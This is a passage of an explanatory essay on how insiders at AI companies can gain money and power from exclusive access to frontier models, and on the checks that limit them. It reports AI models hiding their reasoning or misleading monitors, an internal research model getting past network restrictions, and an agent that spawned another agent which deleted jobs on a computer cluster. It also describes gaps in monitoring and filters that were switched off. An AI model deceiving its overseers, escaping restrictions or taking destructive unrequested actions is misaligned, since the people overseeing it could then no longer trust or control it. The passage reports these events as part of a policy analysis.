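| Capital | Sales, loans and investors' money | Can commit the company's money, within limits set by the board | Savings |
| Staff | Its whole workforce | Can give them orders | Perhaps a small team |
| Legal cover | Contracts, licences and lawyers | Authority to act for the company | Permission to do the job |
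| Distribution | Products and customers | Decides what customers get | Personal contacts |

Suppose the model correctly identifies a share that will return 2 percent after costs. An employee who invests $50,000 of savings makes $1,000. The company could invest $50 million and make $1 million, or somewhat less if its buying raised the price. A chief executive who owned 1 percent of the company would gain $10,000, but would also have a large say in how the company used the full $1 million. Control can therefore matter more than ownership. NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy" In The US* notes that Altman owns no equity in OpenAI, the company he leads.

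The company, the executive and the employee have the same model but differ in two terms of the rule of thumb for leverage: C, the share of the possible gain that their complements allow, and V, the share of the proceeds they can use for their own purposes. A chief executive has a high C when acting for the company but a low V for a private goal, because spending the company's money on it would usually breach their duty.

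An employee comes closest to matching what the company can do when the other resources needed to use the model cost little. Astra solved 10 open problems with about $2,000 worth of tokens, and a mathematician could build a reputation on one such proof if their employer allowed it. The Bun port also needed only one engineer to supervise it, but few employees could pay the $165,000 it would have cost at customer prices.

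### How automation could widen the difference

A chief executive today needs people to carry out a plan, and those people can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. If a questionable project needs 20 engineers, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 agree is 12 percent. If AI agents that never refuse take over 18 of the jobs, the chance that the remaining two engineers agree is 81 percent. Forethought has raised concerns about a more extreme case, in which AI systems obey illegal orders.

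The engineers would also lose bargaining power over pay and company policy, because the company would need them less. They would gain something from automation too, since an engineer with 10 agents might do the work of a small team. But the company decides how many agents each engineer can use, and an executive who can assign 10,000 agents to a project might do without a whole department.

### Selling the model or keeping it

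Big Technology argued in July 2026 that how a company should use its model depends on the size of its lead and the number of close rivals. If one or two companies have a long lead, they should sell access to their models at a high markup. If several companies are level, none can charge much for a model, so they should sell products built on their models. A company with a narrow lead may do best to keep its newest model to itself and use it to build products that competitors with older models cannot match. Big Technology thought OpenAI and Anthropic had a narrow lead.

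The company should keep the model to itself if the gain from exclusive use is larger than the profit from selling access. These invented monthly figures show how the answer can change.

| Position | Profit from selling access | Gain from exclusive use | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead, few rivals | $1 billion | $600 million | Sell |
| Narrow lead, several close rivals | $200 million | $300 million | Keep |
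| No lead | $100 million | None | Sell |

A shorter lead reduces both amounts. In this example, the profit from selling access falls faster, because customers can switch to a rival's nearly equal model. The first row is the most doubtful, because a company with a very long lead might earn more by competing with its customers in every industry than by charging them for access.

A company that kept its best model to itself would also put its existing sales at risk. Anthropic's annualized revenue exceeded $65 billion in 2026. If a fifth of it came from customers who would leave for a better model elsewhere, Anthropic would lose $13 billion a year, about a third of what the trading firm Jane Street took in during 2025. According to Big Technology, hoarding would probably demolish the companies' revenue from selling access, a serious problem for companies preparing to go public. Anthropic has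 since gone public, so the loss would also hurt its shareholders.

In an interview that Big Technology quotes, Altman said he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands" and called concentration of power "a terrifying thing". In the podcast that NDTV describes, he also said he did not think it would be good for OpenAI alone to have it. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is consistent with what he said. But he set no deadline for releasing a model, so OpenAI could follow his policy and still use each model privately for months.

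Companies can also sell to some customers and refuse others, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Axios notes that an advantage in cybersecurity used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models.

### The debate over internal-only models

Anthropic and OpenAI may keep their best models to themselves for safety rather than profit. Mills reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult or impossible to control, and the most advanced have hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. One proposal is to keep the models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through products for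 particular kinds of work, such as science and mathematics.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got past its network restrictions. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

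Mills's sources are anonymous, and neither company has announced that it will stop public releases. But if a company withholds a model for safety reasons and its staff keep using it, the company has the same exclusive access as if it had withheld the model for profit. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. That could mean releasing a model too early, or using it heavily inside the company while outsiders know little about it. A model that misleads its testers may also mislead an insider who relies on its advice.

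Anthropic already uses a strong model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it appears to be more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* suggests that Anthropic may also be withholding Model 2 because it is specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up competitors.

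Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 seems uneven. It scored 62.8 percent on Anthropic's test of substituting for its own researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, though this score is not the share of researchers it could replace. On a broader capability index it was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress, though he suspects this is too low. These scores suggest that the model is more useful for AI research than for gaining an edge in every field.

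### How long insiders have a model first

The delay before release depends partly on when you start counting. The first three rows below come from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

| Model | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of initial training | Public release | About 7 months |
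| o1 | Earliest known existence, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | 10 months |
| Mythos Preview | Internal use | Published test results | 1 month |
| Model 2 | Internal use, by July 2026 | No release planned | Unknown |

Published test results informed outsiders about Mythos Preview without giving them access to it. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee as saying the company never formally planned to make it generally available. Fable 5, the first public model of that class, came out in June, roughly three months after staff began using Mythos Preview.

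Even a short delay before public release can keep insiders ahead most of the time. If a company starts using a better model every four months and releases each one three months later, its staff have a better model than the public does for nine months of every year. With a delay of four months or more, they are always ahead.

Buck and Anders think competition has shortened these delays and would probably now keep OpenAI from holding back a leading model for seven months. They expect delays to grow longer again if one company pulls far ahead, for example because its AI is speeding up its research. That company would then have less reason to release anything. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* also suggests that companies may begin to routinely keep their best models for internal use.

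### What insiders know

Besides using the model, insiders learn things that outsiders do not. Buck's median guess is that working at a leading AI company would currently give him as much useful information as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The AI company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, though he has not done a proper survey.

The estimate is for one researcher who already hears industry gossip, so an ordinary outsider would probably gain more. It also measures how useful the information is for making AI safer, while a trader would value information such as release dates and sales figures.

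Buck and Anders consider knowledge of safety training the most important part of the insiders' advantage. Little is publicly known, for example, about how companies train a model's character. Early knowledge of what new models can do comes second. They consider secret training methods least important, partly because open-weight models are not far behind. There have been exceptions, such as when staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to balance a model's size against its training data before Google DeepMind published the finding.

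An employee at one company has to rely on rumours about the others, and may not know about every project at their own. But Buck and Anders estimate that working as a technical employee closes more than half the information gap between an outside researcher and the company's chief executive. The employee is much closer to the chief executive in knowledge than in money or computing power, so secret information is relatively more useful to an employee than a secret capability. For example, a bet on a release date needs only a few hundred dollars and no team, although the employer may forbid it.

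### What limits private use

Some checks on private use apply whatever the insider wants the model for, while others apply in only one arena or a few.

| Check | Arenas covered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | All | Companies do not record or review everything |
| Colleagues | All | Automation may leave fewer of them |
| The model's own refusals | Restricted subjects, such as cyber security and biology | Some staff have versions that refuse less |
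| Outside evaluators | Whatever they agree to examine | They depend on the company for evidence |
| Insider-trading law | Financial markets | It restricts the use of information more clearly than the use of skill |

Anthropic uses automated systems to review some of its staff's AI use. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an employee whose use the company was not logging. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task, and that agent created another, which deleted many other jobs on a sensitive computer cluster. Anthropic found out only because of the deletions. It believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most capable models. These systems mainly look for models that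 misbehave, so they may be less likely to detect an employee who asks a well-behaved model for something improper.

Colleagues can notice what automated systems miss, and they can warn the public. After Mills's article, US Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Colleagues have a harder time restraining a chief executive than an engineer, because the executive can reassign or dismiss them.

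A model's refusals could restrain both executives and employees, but only if neither group can switch them off. One setting can disable several checks at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The same setting had turned off logging of what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the surviving transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

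Outside evaluators mostly check companies rather than individuals. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says Anthropic gave METR unpublished evidence, including some results of its monitoring for faster AI research. A METR employee also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. But an evaluator looking for catastrophic risks has little reason to ask whether an executive used a model to plan a lobbying campaign. SB 53 requires developers to send California regular summaries of catastrophic risk, but these would not necessarily mention such a campaign either.

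Insider-trading law generally forbids people to trade shares using important confidential information that they have a duty to protect. It could apply to an employee who bought shares because of an unannounced discovery. It is less clear whether it applies to an employee who trades on a private model's analysis of public company accounts, since only the analysis is secret. The employer can still forbid this as an improper use of its computers, whereas the company needs no one's permission to use them for the same trade.

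There is little public evidence that insiders have misused models. In April 2026, contractors obtained unauthorised access to several Anthropic models, and could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out. ai.rud.is does not report what the contractors did with the models, and describes no case of an employee or executive using one for private profit or political gain. Because the records are incomplete, the lack of a reported case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. The suspicious bets on OpenAI's release date involved information about a model, but nobody has shown that the bettors used one. The best-documented cyber incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, involved models acting without orders.
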